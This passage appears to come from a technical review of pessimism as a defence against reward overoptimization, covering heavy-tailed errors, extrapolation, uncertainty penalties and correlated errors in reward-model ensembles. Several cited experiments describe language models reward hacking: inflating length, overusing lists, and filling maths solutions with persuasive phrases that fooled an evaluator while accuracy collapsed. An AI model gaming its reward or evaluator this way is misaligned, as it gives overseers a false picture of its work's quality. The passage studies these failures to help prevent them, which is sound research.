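Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, constructed an extreme version of the second pair. One option is certainly worth 0. Each of the others has a posterior mean of κσ and a posterior standard deviation of σ, so every lower bound is 0. A pessimist who breaks the tie in favour of the certain option gives up κσ on average. For ten options, their formulas imply that the 90th percentile of regret is at least (κ + 2.0)σ for this pessimist and at most 4.3σ for a rule that picks the highest posterior mean. The pessimist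 is therefore guaranteed to do worse on this measure once κ exceeds about 2.3, and an earlier pessimistic method would set κ at 10.7 here.

In their simulations, Petrik and colleagues found no κ at which that method beat choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. However, the simulated optimizer had the correct prior, which is the best case for averaging over the posterior. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) describes a similar worst case for the lower-bound rule without assuming a prior. In that case, the best option has the fewest trials and the value of every other option is known.

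Pessimism has an advantage when the prior is wrong. If the true values average 2 instead of 5, the expected value of D is only 3.2 and C is the better choice, as it is for any average below about 3.1. An optimizer that wrongly assumes an average of 5 will still pick D, whereas the lower bound doesn't use the average. Simulations by Xiao and colleagues, whose rules also have no prior, are consistent with this. With 100 options and records that often included the best option or one nearly as good, the pessimistic rule beat both the greedy and the optimistic one. When a group of near-best options had only a few trials each, the optimistic rule won.

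The designer may also care about more than the average. D has about an 8% chance of a true value below 3, and C has almost no chance of one, so C is the sensible choice if anything below 3 would be a disaster. Petrik and colleagues agree that a preference for low uncertainty makes sense if the aim is to maximize the value that the optimizer can guarantee with high confidence, but they object to using the same rule to minimize regret.

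### Heavy-tailed noise

Very large errors are extremely rare when noise follows a bell curve. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a standard example.

The variance-share formula fails under heavy tails, because noise no longer accounts for a constant share of a high score. Suppose the skill test usually has a noise standard deviation of 1, but one test in a hundred malfunctions and has a noise standard deviation of 20. (This mixture isn't strictly heavy-tailed, but the effect is similar.) A score of 8 still implies an expected skill of 7.4, and a score of 12 implies 9.9, but a score of 15 implies only 5.4, because it almost certainly came from a malfunction.

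If nobody can tell which tests malfunctioned, the noise has the same overall standard deviation, 2.2, for every player. The penalty is then the same for everyone, so the pessimist picks the player who scored 15. The ordinary shrinkage formula with the overall variance also fails, because it predicts a skill of 9.4 for that player. Shrinkage gives the right answer only if the model includes malfunctions.

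In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider an optimizer that accepts only options with scores above a threshold, and prove two results about the limit as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected goal eventually returns to its average over all options, as if there had been no selection. If the error has a very light tail and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit.

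El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a goal that is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an error that follows a power law, a common type of heavy-tailed distribution. The expected value of the goal rises at first as selection gets stricter, and then drops sharply. They derive from this a rough warning that selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive if the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9. Taking only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. This warning applies when the error has the heavier tail. If the goal has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, the highest scores are an excellent guide to the goal.

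A penalty based on the standard deviation can still be a valid error bound when the shape of the noise is unknown, but it may have to be very large. If the noise follows a bell curve, a penalty of about 4.1 standard deviations covers the errors of 1,000 options at once with 95% probability. For noise of unknown shape, the standard guarantee is Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability of an error larger than κ standard deviations to at most 1/κ². Covering 1,000 options then takes up to √(1,000/0.05), or about 141, standard deviations. With a penalty that large, the pessimist would mostly pick the option with the least noise, regardless of its score.

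A penalty on standard deviation doesn't change the choice if all the options have the same standard deviation, however large the penalty is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal is worse. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls toward minus infinity. The options' errors differ only in their tails, and the standard deviation doesn't measure that difference.

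Heavy tails also weaken the main substitute for pessimism, which is to keep a language model close to its reference model. The guarantees for that approach assumed rewards between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues show that if rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. It can do this by slightly raising the probability of answers that score above some very high level t, to c/t for some fixed c. This adds roughly c to the average reward, and the distance from the reference model shrinks toward zero as t rises. The true value of the answers may not improve. Bounding the reward prevents this, but in stock trading, for example, a cap would hide the large gains and losses that matter most.

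Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, using 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 answers from a Llama model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly like bell curves, and one was ambiguous. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. The models were also small by current standards.

If light-tailed errors were also independent of quality, optimizing harder would keep improving the answers, but in practice it often makes them worse. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on the true value, in which case light tails don't protect against this. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. The expected goal falls toward its minimum as selection gets stricter, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

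Pessimism can cope with some kinds of dependence between the noise and the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for options with true values above 1 or below −1, and has a noise standard deviation of 2 for the mediocre options in between. A score of 4 is then about 150 times as likely to come from a lucky mediocre option as from an excellent one. Options that score 4 have an expected true value of about 0.3, compared with about 0.9 for those that score 2, so stricter selection on the score can backfire. But if the optimizer can see which scores are noisy, a pessimist with κ = 1 prefers an exact 4 to any noisy score below 6. With a fixed κ, the failure returns when there are enough mediocre options, because one will score high enough to win despite the penalty. The penalty therefore has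 to grow with the number of options.

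## Does pessimism stop the optimizer from extrapolating too far?

Pessimism stops an optimizer from extrapolating too far if the penalty outgrows the estimate as options get further from the data. Whether it does depends on the model that supplies the uncertainty, and with a fitted straight line it often doesn't. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes to extremal Goodhart. Better statistics can help when the model is too simple for the new region, but not when the relationship itself changes somewhere beyond all the data.

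### A model that is too simple

Farmers face this problem when they decide how much nitrogen fertilizer to use. Corn yield rises with the dose and then levels off or falls, so the recommended dose depends on the curve an agronomist fits to field trials. *Comparison of Models for Describing Corn Yield Response to Nitrogen Fertilizer* (Cerrato and Blackmer, 1990) compared five common curves on 12 sets of trial data with 10 doses each. The curves implied similar maximum yields but different optimal doses. *Quadratic and Quadratic-Plus-Plateau Models for Predicting Optimal Nitrogen Rate of Corn* (Bullock and Bullock, 1994) compared a plain parabola with one that turns into a flat line, using 10 to 12 years of data from Illinois. It found a systematic bias in the plain parabola, which the University of Illinois had used to make its recommendations.

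The error is larger on this made-up farm. The true yield, in bushels per acre, is 80 + 0.7x − 0.002x² for a dose of x pounds of nitrogen per acre. The best dose is 175 pounds, which yields 141 bushels. The farmer tests six doses from 0 to 100 pounds, with random variation of about 8 bushels per plot, and fits the straight line 83 + 0.5x. Between 0 and 100 pounds, the line is within 3 bushels of the true yield, so the farmer can't detect the curve through the noise.

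The standard error of the fitted line at dose x is

√( s²/n + (x − x̄)² · se(b)² )

where s is the variation per plot, n is the number of plots, x̄ is the average tested dose, and se(b) is the standard error of the slope b. The lower bound is the line minus κ times this quantity. Far from the data, the s²/n term hardly matters and the penalty is close to κ · se(b) · (x − x̄). The slope of the lower bound therefore tends to

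b − κ · se(b)

On this farm b = 0.5 and se(b) = 0.1, so with κ = 2 the slope of the lower bound tends to 0.3 bushels per pound of nitrogen. Because the lower bound keeps rising, the pessimist applies as much nitrogen as the equipment allows. At 400 pounds the lower bound is 213 bushels, but the true yield is 40.

The pessimist would stop raising the dose only if κ were above b / se(b), which is 5 here. More data from the same range makes the problem worse by raising this threshold. With four times as many plots at the same six doses, se(b) falls to 0.05 and κ would have to exceed 10.

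The standard error correctly measures how uncertain the slope is if the relationship is linear, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the relationship is nonlinear.

Pessimism helps if the farmer fits a parabola instead. The true curvature is −0.002, but the estimate from six plots has a standard error of about 0.0034. In about 28% of trials, the fitted parabola would therefore bend upward, and a greedy farmer would apply the maximum dose. With κ = 2, the lower bound eventually bends upward as the dose increases in only about 0.5% of trials. If the estimates are exactly right, the pessimistic farmer applies 92 pounds and harvests about 127 bushels, 14 fewer than the best dose would give. So pessimism can protect against errors from a term that a simpler model would omit, if the designer includes that term and accounts for the uncertainty the data leave about it.

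Reward models can have the same weakness as the straight line. A typical reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate the uncertainty from this last step alone, as

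c · √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where e is the answer's embedding, M summarizes the embeddings in the training data, and c depends on the data and the desired confidence. This is the counterpart of the straight-line formula for many dimensions. If an embedding moves further and further in one direction, the score and the penalty both end up growing in proportion to the distance. The lower bound then keeps rising in any direction in which the score grows faster.

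The formula takes little compute and needs no ensemble. In a test with known rewards, Zhang and colleagues found that it tracked the reward model's errors well. Their proof that it bounds the error assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that the embedding captures whatever makes an answer good.

### Uncertainty that grows fast enough

A Gaussian process avoids runaway extrapolation by assuming that a measurement at one dose carries less and less information about doses further away. It treats the yields at all doses as random quantities that jointly follow a bell curve. Before any measurement, each yield has the same mean m and standard deviation σ. A function called the kernel determines how strongly the yields at two doses are correlated. The kernel is stationary if this depends only on the distance d between the doses. A common choice gives a correlation of

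ρ = e^(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ, the length-scale, determines how quickly the correlation fades.

Suppose the farmer has a single, nearly exact measurement y. At a distance d from it, the estimate is m + ρ · (y − m) and the uncertainty is σ · √(1 − ρ²). As d grows, ρ goes to zero, so the estimate returns to m, the uncertainty returns to σ, and the lower bound tends to the constant m − κσ. With more measurements the formulas require matrix algebra, but the limit is the same because the correlation with every measurement goes to zero.

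The table compares this with the straight line. The Gaussian process has m = 100, σ = 20, ℓ = 50 and one measurement of 130 bushels at 100 pounds. Both models use κ = 2.

| Dose | True yield | Line: estimate | Line: lower bound | Gaussian process: estimate | Gaussian process: lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 130 | 133 | 121 | 130 | **130** |
| 150 | 140 | 158 | 137 | 118 | 86 |
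| 200 | 140 | 183 | 152 | 104 | 64 |
| 300 | 110 | 233 | 183 | 100 | 60 |
| 400 | 40 | 283 | **213** | 100 | 60 |

With the straight line, the pessimistic optimizer applies 400 pounds, and the field yields half as much as it would without fertilizer. With the Gaussian process, it stays at 100 pounds, and the field yields 11 bushels less than it would at the best dose.

Machine learning researchers call an uncertainty estimate distance-aware if it grows as inputs move away from the training data. The straight line's standard error is distance-aware, but it grows too slowly to offset the rising estimate.

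The Gaussian process's lower bound turns back down because of the designer's assumptions, not because of the data. If the designer replaces the constant m with a rising line, the lower bound far from the data is that line minus a constant, so it rises forever. A linear kernel, under which distant doses stay correlated, reproduces the straight-line model. A constant m can also fail if it is too high. With m = 200, the lower bound far from the data would be 160, and the pessimist would choose an untested dose over the tested one. The rule works only if m − κσ is below the lower bound of some tested option.

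### A change of regime

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of a regime change, data from below the threshold contain no information about how the proxy relates to the goal above it, so no statistical method can derive a valid error bound above the threshold from those data alone. In one of their examples, the relation between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. A model that describes the wind perfectly within that layer could still be wrong above it.

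A pessimistic optimizer can avoid harm from a regime change without predicting what happens after it. In the fertilizer table, the Gaussian process has a lower bound of 60 at 400 pounds. That bound is wrong, since the true yield is 40, but the optimizer still chooses the tested dose, which has a lower bound of 130. More generally, the optimizer won't choose an unfamiliar option if every unfamiliar option has a lower bound below that of some familiar option.

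Pessimism discourages doses far outside the tested range whether or not they are harmful, so the optimizer would stay at 100 pounds even if yields doubled above 200. A threshold just beyond the tested doses is also dangerous, because a smooth kernel gives 105 pounds almost the same predicted yield and uncertainty as 100.

The penalty also fails when its measure of familiarity ignores a feature that matters. The farmer's kernel compares only doses. In a drought or on a sandier field, a dose of 100 pounds is still at distance zero from the trial, so the penalty is close to zero even though the trial is now a poor guide. The farmer could add rainfall and soil type to the kernel, but would first have to know that they matter. Choosing features is harder for chatbot answers, which can differ in far more ways than cornfields can.

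### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues let a neural network learn what a familiar answer looks like. Their method, which they call caution, reverses a technique from reinforcement learning called curiosity, in which a program earns extra reward for reaching situations that it predicts badly. It works as follows:

1. The designer freezes the reward model and records its internal state after the first ten layers, which is a long list of numbers for each answer.
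2. A simpler network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for ordinary answers. Yu and colleagues used answers that the language model itself had given to up to 5,000 training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
3. For a new answer, the penalty is the squared distance between the predictor's output and the reward model's actual internal state.

The predictor tends to be accurate on answers like those it trained on and inaccurate on others. Training it doesn't require labels showing which answers are correct, and computing the penalty takes about as much compute as running the reward model.

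Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K, then tested the method on new GSM8K problems, a harder mathematics set called MATH-500, and the varied reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard. The table gives the percentage of correct picks from 512 candidate answers.

| Tasks | Reward score only | Reward score minus penalty | Penalty only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 71.5 | **81.1** | 80.3 |
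| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | **11.9** |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | **22.1** |

The lower-confidence-bound rule beat the plain reward score on all three. On GSM8K, it reached 81.1%, compared with 79.3% for the plain score at its best number of candidates, so the penalty helped more than limiting the number of candidates could have.

The last column shows that on the two sets of tasks the predictor had not trained on, the optimizer did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar answer. This is odd because if the reward score were a noisy but useful estimate, ignoring it should make the choice worse.

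Yu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problems. On problems much harder than those in its training data, the reward model gives high scores to answers that look like good reasoning, whether or not they are correct. The penalty was too weak to cancel these errors when combined with the score, but the penalty alone was unaffected by them.

Familiarity may also have directly indicated correctness. On BigBench-Hard, selecting answers by reward alone never got above 17.3% accuracy for any number of candidates. That includes a single candidate, which is just a random answer, so a random answer is correct at most about 17% of the time. Picking the most familiar answer did better than that.

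Part of the improvement may come from formatting. The GSM8K prompt includes an instruction to put the final number after a row of hash marks. Yu and colleagues describe a question about laundry for which the answer that the reward model scored highest, out of 1,000, was long, wrong and incorrectly formatted. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. For another question, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty filters out badly formatted answers on easy problems, but their experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from this. The results are strong evidence that avoiding unfamiliar answers helps, but weaker evidence that the penalty measures the reward model's error.

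How much the penalty helps depends on how it measures familiarity. Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's internal state with the output of a network with random weights, the standard form of the curiosity technique. On GSM8K, the best accuracy with 512 candidates was 74.9% with the random network, 81.0% with the original features, and 71.2% with no penalty. So it isn't enough to detect that an answer is unusual in some arbitrary respect.

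They also tried more elaborate predictors that copied the reward model's architecture. These reproduced the reward model's internal state about twice as accurately but selected slightly worse answers, because they were also accurate on unfamiliar answers.

Yu and colleagues make the assumption behind this argument explicit in their theorem. In their simplified model, the reward model is exactly right about familiar features and the true reward doesn't depend on unfamiliar ones, so avoiding unfamiliar features sacrifices little true reward. In practice, an unusual answer can be excellent, and a reward model can be wrong about ordinary answers.

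### Disagreement as a sign of distance

Ensembles offer another way to detect unfamiliar answers, since models that agree on their training data may disagree elsewhere. Coste and colleagues tested this in 2023 with five reward models of 44 million parameters each. A reward model with seven billion parameters stood in for human judgment, both labelling the training preferences and grading the final answers. In one version, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

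When an ensemble of reward models selected from up to 12,500 candidates, the final grade was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and 75% higher with noisy ones than the average result for a single reward model. Quality didn't decline as the number of candidates grew under either pessimistic rule, taking the lowest score or penalizing variance.

Not all of this improvement is due to pessimism. With clean labels, averaging the five scores also produced gains of up to about 30%, so most of the improvement may come from having five models instead of one. The case for pessimism is stronger with noisy labels, where averaging eventually led to worse answers. Three reward models did noticeably worse than four, but a fifth added little. An ensemble can flag only answers that its members score differently, so it gives no protection when they all extrapolate the same way.

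### Training a language model with a penalty

Unlike best-of-N, training changes the language model itself, so the answers can move much further from the data. Coste and colleagues also used their ensembles with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the language model in many small steps. Pessimism alone reduced the decline in quality but didn't prevent it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the reference model, with a weight of 0.01, prevented the decline without a noticeable loss in quality. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 20 times as large to prevent the decline, and quality suffered.

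Pessimism seems to have helped because the variance penalty kept the language model close to answers on which the reward models agreed. When training maximized the average score under noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble's five reward models grew by about 2.5 times. With the penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

Penalizing each answer separately can be too cautious, because it amounts to assuming that the reward model is wrong in the worst possible way about every answer at once. Zhang and colleagues instead find the worst set of final-layer weights that is still plausible given the data, and apply the same weights to all answers. They prove that this is less pessimistic than penalizing answers one by one. Their method did better than ordinary PPO and existing uncertainty-based methods in human-assisted evaluations on dialogue and summarization.

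*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives unreliable rewards less influence on training. It estimates uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on separate calibration data to set the width of its error bars. The paper reports better calibration and less reward hacking on three preference datasets. But the standard guarantee for conformal prediction applies only to new cases that resemble the calibration data, and training moves the language model's outputs away from that data.

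Some researchers think a good pessimistic reward could replace the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic, then trains the language model without that penalty. Without the penalty, training on the ordinary reward model led to reward hacking, but training on the pessimistic one didn't. Pessimistic training also produced good policies far from the reference model, which the usual penalty would have ruled out.

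*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect pessimism to limit extrapolation. Distance from the reference model measures how much the answers have changed, but not how uncertain their quality is. The paper's method uses a preference model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The uncertainty set contains every preference model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and the method trains the language model against whichever of them rates its answers lowest.

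They also found that pessimism can push an optimizer toward unfamiliar answers. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C. The data show that people always prefer A to B, and nobody has compared C with anything. The language model competes against an opponent who may give any answer, and the plausible preference model that is worst for the language model decides who wins. If the opponent gives C, the language model loses with A or B and draws only with C. The safest strategy is therefore to give A half the time and C the other half, even though nothing is known about C.

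This doesn't happen with an ordinary reward model, because pessimism gives C a low score and the language model avoids it. With preferences, the remedy is to restrict the opponent to answers that the data cover. The best strategy in the example is then to always give A. Gupta and colleagues prove that, apart from an error term, people at least half the time prefer the resulting policy to any other policy that the data cover well.

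The experiments tested two versions of the method, P3O with a preference model and PRPO with a reward model. Both left out the explicit restriction to covered answers because the reference model was already similar to the source of the data. An AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged the results. On summaries, it preferred P3O to three methods without pessimism in 63% to 66% of comparisons. The methods without pessimism learned to write overly long summaries, while the summaries from P3O and PRPO stayed about as long as those people had preferred in the training data.

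REINFORCE, an older method without pessimism, stayed closer to the reference model than the pessimistic methods P3O and PRPO did, but it still exploited length. A limit on distance from the reference model would therefore have restricted the two pessimistic methods more than the method that exploited length.

The result was less clear on the helpful-assistant task. REINFORCE learned to format nearly every answer as a list. Nash-EMA, which uses a preference model without pessimism, wrote answers 40% to 50% longer than P3O's and used lists more than half the time. Even so, the judge preferred Nash-EMA to P3O in 67% of comparisons. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias toward long answers, which the preference model used in training shared. When they instructed the judge to consider both helpfulness and brevity, P3O did much better than Nash-EMA.

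## Why does pessimism miss errors that all the models share?

If every reward model in an ensemble gives the same undeserved bonus to answers with lists, the bonus causes no disagreement, so the penalty for disagreement doesn't offset it.

### Shared and individual error

Suppose that J reward models score the same answer on a common scale, and that model j gives it a score of

G + c + uⱼ

Here G is the answer's true quality, c is the shared error, which is the same for every model, and uⱼ is model j's individual error. Both kinds of error vary from answer to answer. (An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt would be harmless, since it can't change which answer wins.)

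*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that averaging and disagreement respond to different parts of the error. Averaging J scores divides the variance of their individual errors by J, because independent errors partly cancel, but it leaves the shared error c unchanged. To measure disagreement, we subtract the average from each score, which removes both G and c and leaves only individual error.

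If each model's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the shared part has variance ρσ². The error of the average score then has variance

σ² · (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

For five models with σ² = 1, this gives:

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of the shared error | 0 | 0.8 |
| Variance of the individual errors after averaging | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Total error variance of the average score | **0.2** | **0.84** |
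| Expected variance among the five scores | **0.8** | **0.16** |

The two bold rows always add up to σ², so the models disagree less as the error of their average grows. When their errors are uncorrelated, the spread of their scores is about twice the typical error of the average. At ρ = 0.8, the spread is less than half the typical error.

A larger κ could make the penalty big enough on average, but the penalty would still be no larger for answers with a large shared error than for other answers. Adding a shared error c to all five scores raises the mean and the lowest score by c and leaves the variance unchanged, so the result of each of the three rules includes the full error. The general formula of Hahami and colleagues, which includes all three rules as special cases, also rises by exactly c.

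### Two explanations for the same scores

A cleverer rule can't fix this if it uses nothing but the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove this by taking any amount h that depends on the answer, adding it to the true quality, and subtracting it from every model's error. Each score is the sum of quality and error, so no score changes, and neither does the disagreement. (They require h to average zero over the candidates, but adding a constant to every answer's quality wouldn't change which one is best.)

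In this made-up example, five reward models score a chatbot's two candidate answers. The last two columns give each answer's true quality under two hypotheses about lists.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Quality if lists help readers | Quality if they don't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paragraphs | 7, 7, 7, 6, 8 | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 7 | **7** |
| List | 8, 8, 9, 9, 8 | **8.4** | **8** | **8.28** | **8.4** | 5 |

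If lists help readers, the average scores are exactly right and every rule picks the better answer. If they don't, the reward models share an error of 3.4 on the list, and every rule picks the worse answer and loses 2 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so a lower bound that depends only on them must lead to the same choice. The variance penalty slightly widens the list's lead, because the models disagree less about the list than about the paragraphs.

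A designer who suspects a shared error could subtract 3.4 from both average scores. Both results would be valid lower bounds, but the list would still score higher. To change the ranking, the designer would need to penalize lists more than paragraphs, and nothing in the scores justifies that. A distance-aware penalty uses the content of the answer as well as its scores, so it could justify a larger penalty for lists if they were rare in the training data.

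### How much a search can exploit

Afrin and Shihab also limit how much damage a search can do when the optimizer picks the highest average score out of K candidates (K is their letter for the N in best-of-N). They assume that the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's. If v is the variance of the average score's error and the errors do follow a bell curve, then on average

- the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v · log K), apart from any constant offset for the prompt
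- the winner's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most 2√(2v · log K).

The regret limit is twice the overstatement limit because the optimizer can overrate the winner and underrate the best candidate at the same time.

For the five models above and 32 candidates, the overstatement limit is 1.18 at ρ = 0 and 2.41 at ρ = 0.8. With 1,024 candidates, the limits are 1.67 and 3.41. If the models' errors were uncorrelated, adding more models would bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero. At ρ = 0.8, even infinitely many models would lower the limit for 32 candidates only from 2.41 to 2.35.

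These limits apply to the average score, or to any other fixed weighting of the models, but not to a penalized score or the lowest score, so we can't use them to predict how well a pessimist would do. They can also be very loose. In simulations with bell-shaped errors, regret never exceeded 12% of its limit.

The limits also hold for an adaptive search, which uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, but only under a strong condition. Given everything the search has found so far, the next candidate's error must still average zero and have light tails. A search that finds the list bonus and starts producing more lists violates this condition, because its next candidate will probably be overrated. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated training of a language model can fail this way.

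One experiment compared several ways of combining scores from five real reward models, using 120 school mathematics problems with 32 candidate answers each. Choosing answers by their average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Choosing by the lowest score and penalizing disagreement each gave 10.8%, which is one more problem out of 120. This is weak evidence against pessimism, because the language model was so small that only 3% of its answers were correct. Averaging all five reward models did lead to correct choices more often than using single models.

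### Real reward models with shared habits

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran a larger experiment on how varied an ensemble has to be. They trained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version into five reward models for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are consistent with the source text. This produced 25 reward models per task and size.

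The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they diverged under optimization. On the Reddit and assistant tasks, two reward models from different initial training runs gave their highest scores to different candidates out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same initial run overrated each other's top candidates, so they shared much of their error. Each of Coste and colleagues' five-member ensembles used models from the same initial run.

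Eisenstein and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of five-member ensemble, one with a different initial run for each member and one with the same initial run for all. They used the largest size (three billion parameters) to select Reddit summaries and had a still larger reward model compare the winners with ordinary summaries:

| Selection by | Share of comparisons won |
| --- | --- |
| A single reward model | 85.3% |
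| Average of five with the same initial run | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different initial runs | **90%** |

So variety helped, but pessimism added little. Averaging the scores usually matched or nearly matched any other rule, including one that subtracted their standard deviation. Taking the lowest score was worse overall, although pessimistic rules did slightly better on Reddit summaries with smaller reward models.

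The larger reward model may have scored the answers too highly because it was trained on the same preference data. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model, showed more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues then trained language models against the more varied ensembles and looked for changes in style. Lists appeared in about 50% of the trained assistant's answers, although only about 8% of answers in the preference data had contained lists and people hadn't favoured them. The same thing happened when three of the five reward models were used alone. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the post. On the third task, which rewarded consistency with the source, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

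These ensembles used the average score, so the results don't directly test a penalized score. But Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all the members rated these changes as improvements, in which case a penalty for disagreement would have had little effect. They say this happens because ensembles measure uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data. Training can push a language model's answers into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Confounding in the preference data could also cause shared errors, since all the members learn from the same comparisons.

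*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding more reward models of the same kind doesn't remove such a bias. Suppose a designer draws n reward models independently from one training process, averages their scores, and trains a language model optimally with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. As n grows, the true reward approaches the level reached by optimizing the mean reward of the whole process, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This is the ideal result if the mean equals the true reward, but if the mean includes a bonus for lists, the ensemble converges to a language model that exploits the bonus.

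For example, suppose 10% of the reference model's answers contain lists, lists are no better or worse than other answers, and every reward model gives them a bonus of 1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a list by e^(1/w), where w is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With w = 0.5, lists make up 45% of the answers, and with w = 0.25 they make up 86%. Adding more reward models doesn't change these figures, and neither does using the lowest score, because every model's score includes the bonus.

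### More diverse models

Pessimism can work if at least one model lacks the bias, because the bias then makes the models disagree. In the table of two answers, suppose the fifth model had no bias toward lists and gave the list a 5 instead of an 8. The average would still favour the list, by 7.8 to 7. But the list's lowest score would be 5, compared with 6 for the paragraphs, and its variance-penalized score would be 6.72, compared with 6.8. Both pessimistic rules would pick the paragraphs. This is an advantage over averaging, but the designer has to find a model that doesn't share the error.

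Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that have no publicly stated connection. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions in a benchmark, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

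*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the variance formula, nine such models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 91% of the time.

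A lower correlation between models' errors doesn't necessarily mean many fewer joint errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs of models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same one reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. One reason is that even models with independent errors sometimes make the same mistake by chance. If each of two such models accepts 20% of false claims, both will accept 4% of them.

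Diversity also failed in an experiment with much stronger optimization. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on school mathematics problems, and its reward depended on how likely an evaluator model was to answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. By then the solutions were full of phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

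Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators from different model families didn't prevent the collapse. The Qwen model found formulaic solutions that most evaluators accepted. Since not all of them did, taking the lowest score might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Measuring the goal from outside

In the same experiment, a small amount of outside information worked much better than extra evaluators. When the evaluator's prompt included the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. The paper suggests that the known answers keep the evaluator's standard of correctness from drifting.

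This remedy works only if some problems have trustworthy answers and the shared error shows up on those problems. The error was easy to expose here because the evaluator could be fooled in much the same way on any mathematics problem. A bonus for lists that affects only open-ended questions would be harder to catch, because those questions have no answer key.

Without an answer key, a designer can compare the ensemble with another measurement of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. In this comparison, noise in the anchor looks the same as error that the models share. If the ensemble's average score has an error e and the anchor has an error a, subtracting the anchor from the average score gives e − a. When the two errors are independent, the variance of this difference is the variance of e plus the variance of a.

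The correction uses two anchors with errors a₁ and a₂. The designer calculates e − a₁ and e − a₂ for many answers and takes the covariance of the two differences. If all three errors are independent, the anchors' errors cancel out and the covariance equals the variance of e. In a simulation where the variance of e was 0.625 and each anchor's error had a variance of 1, the estimate was 1.626 with one anchor and 0.623 with two.

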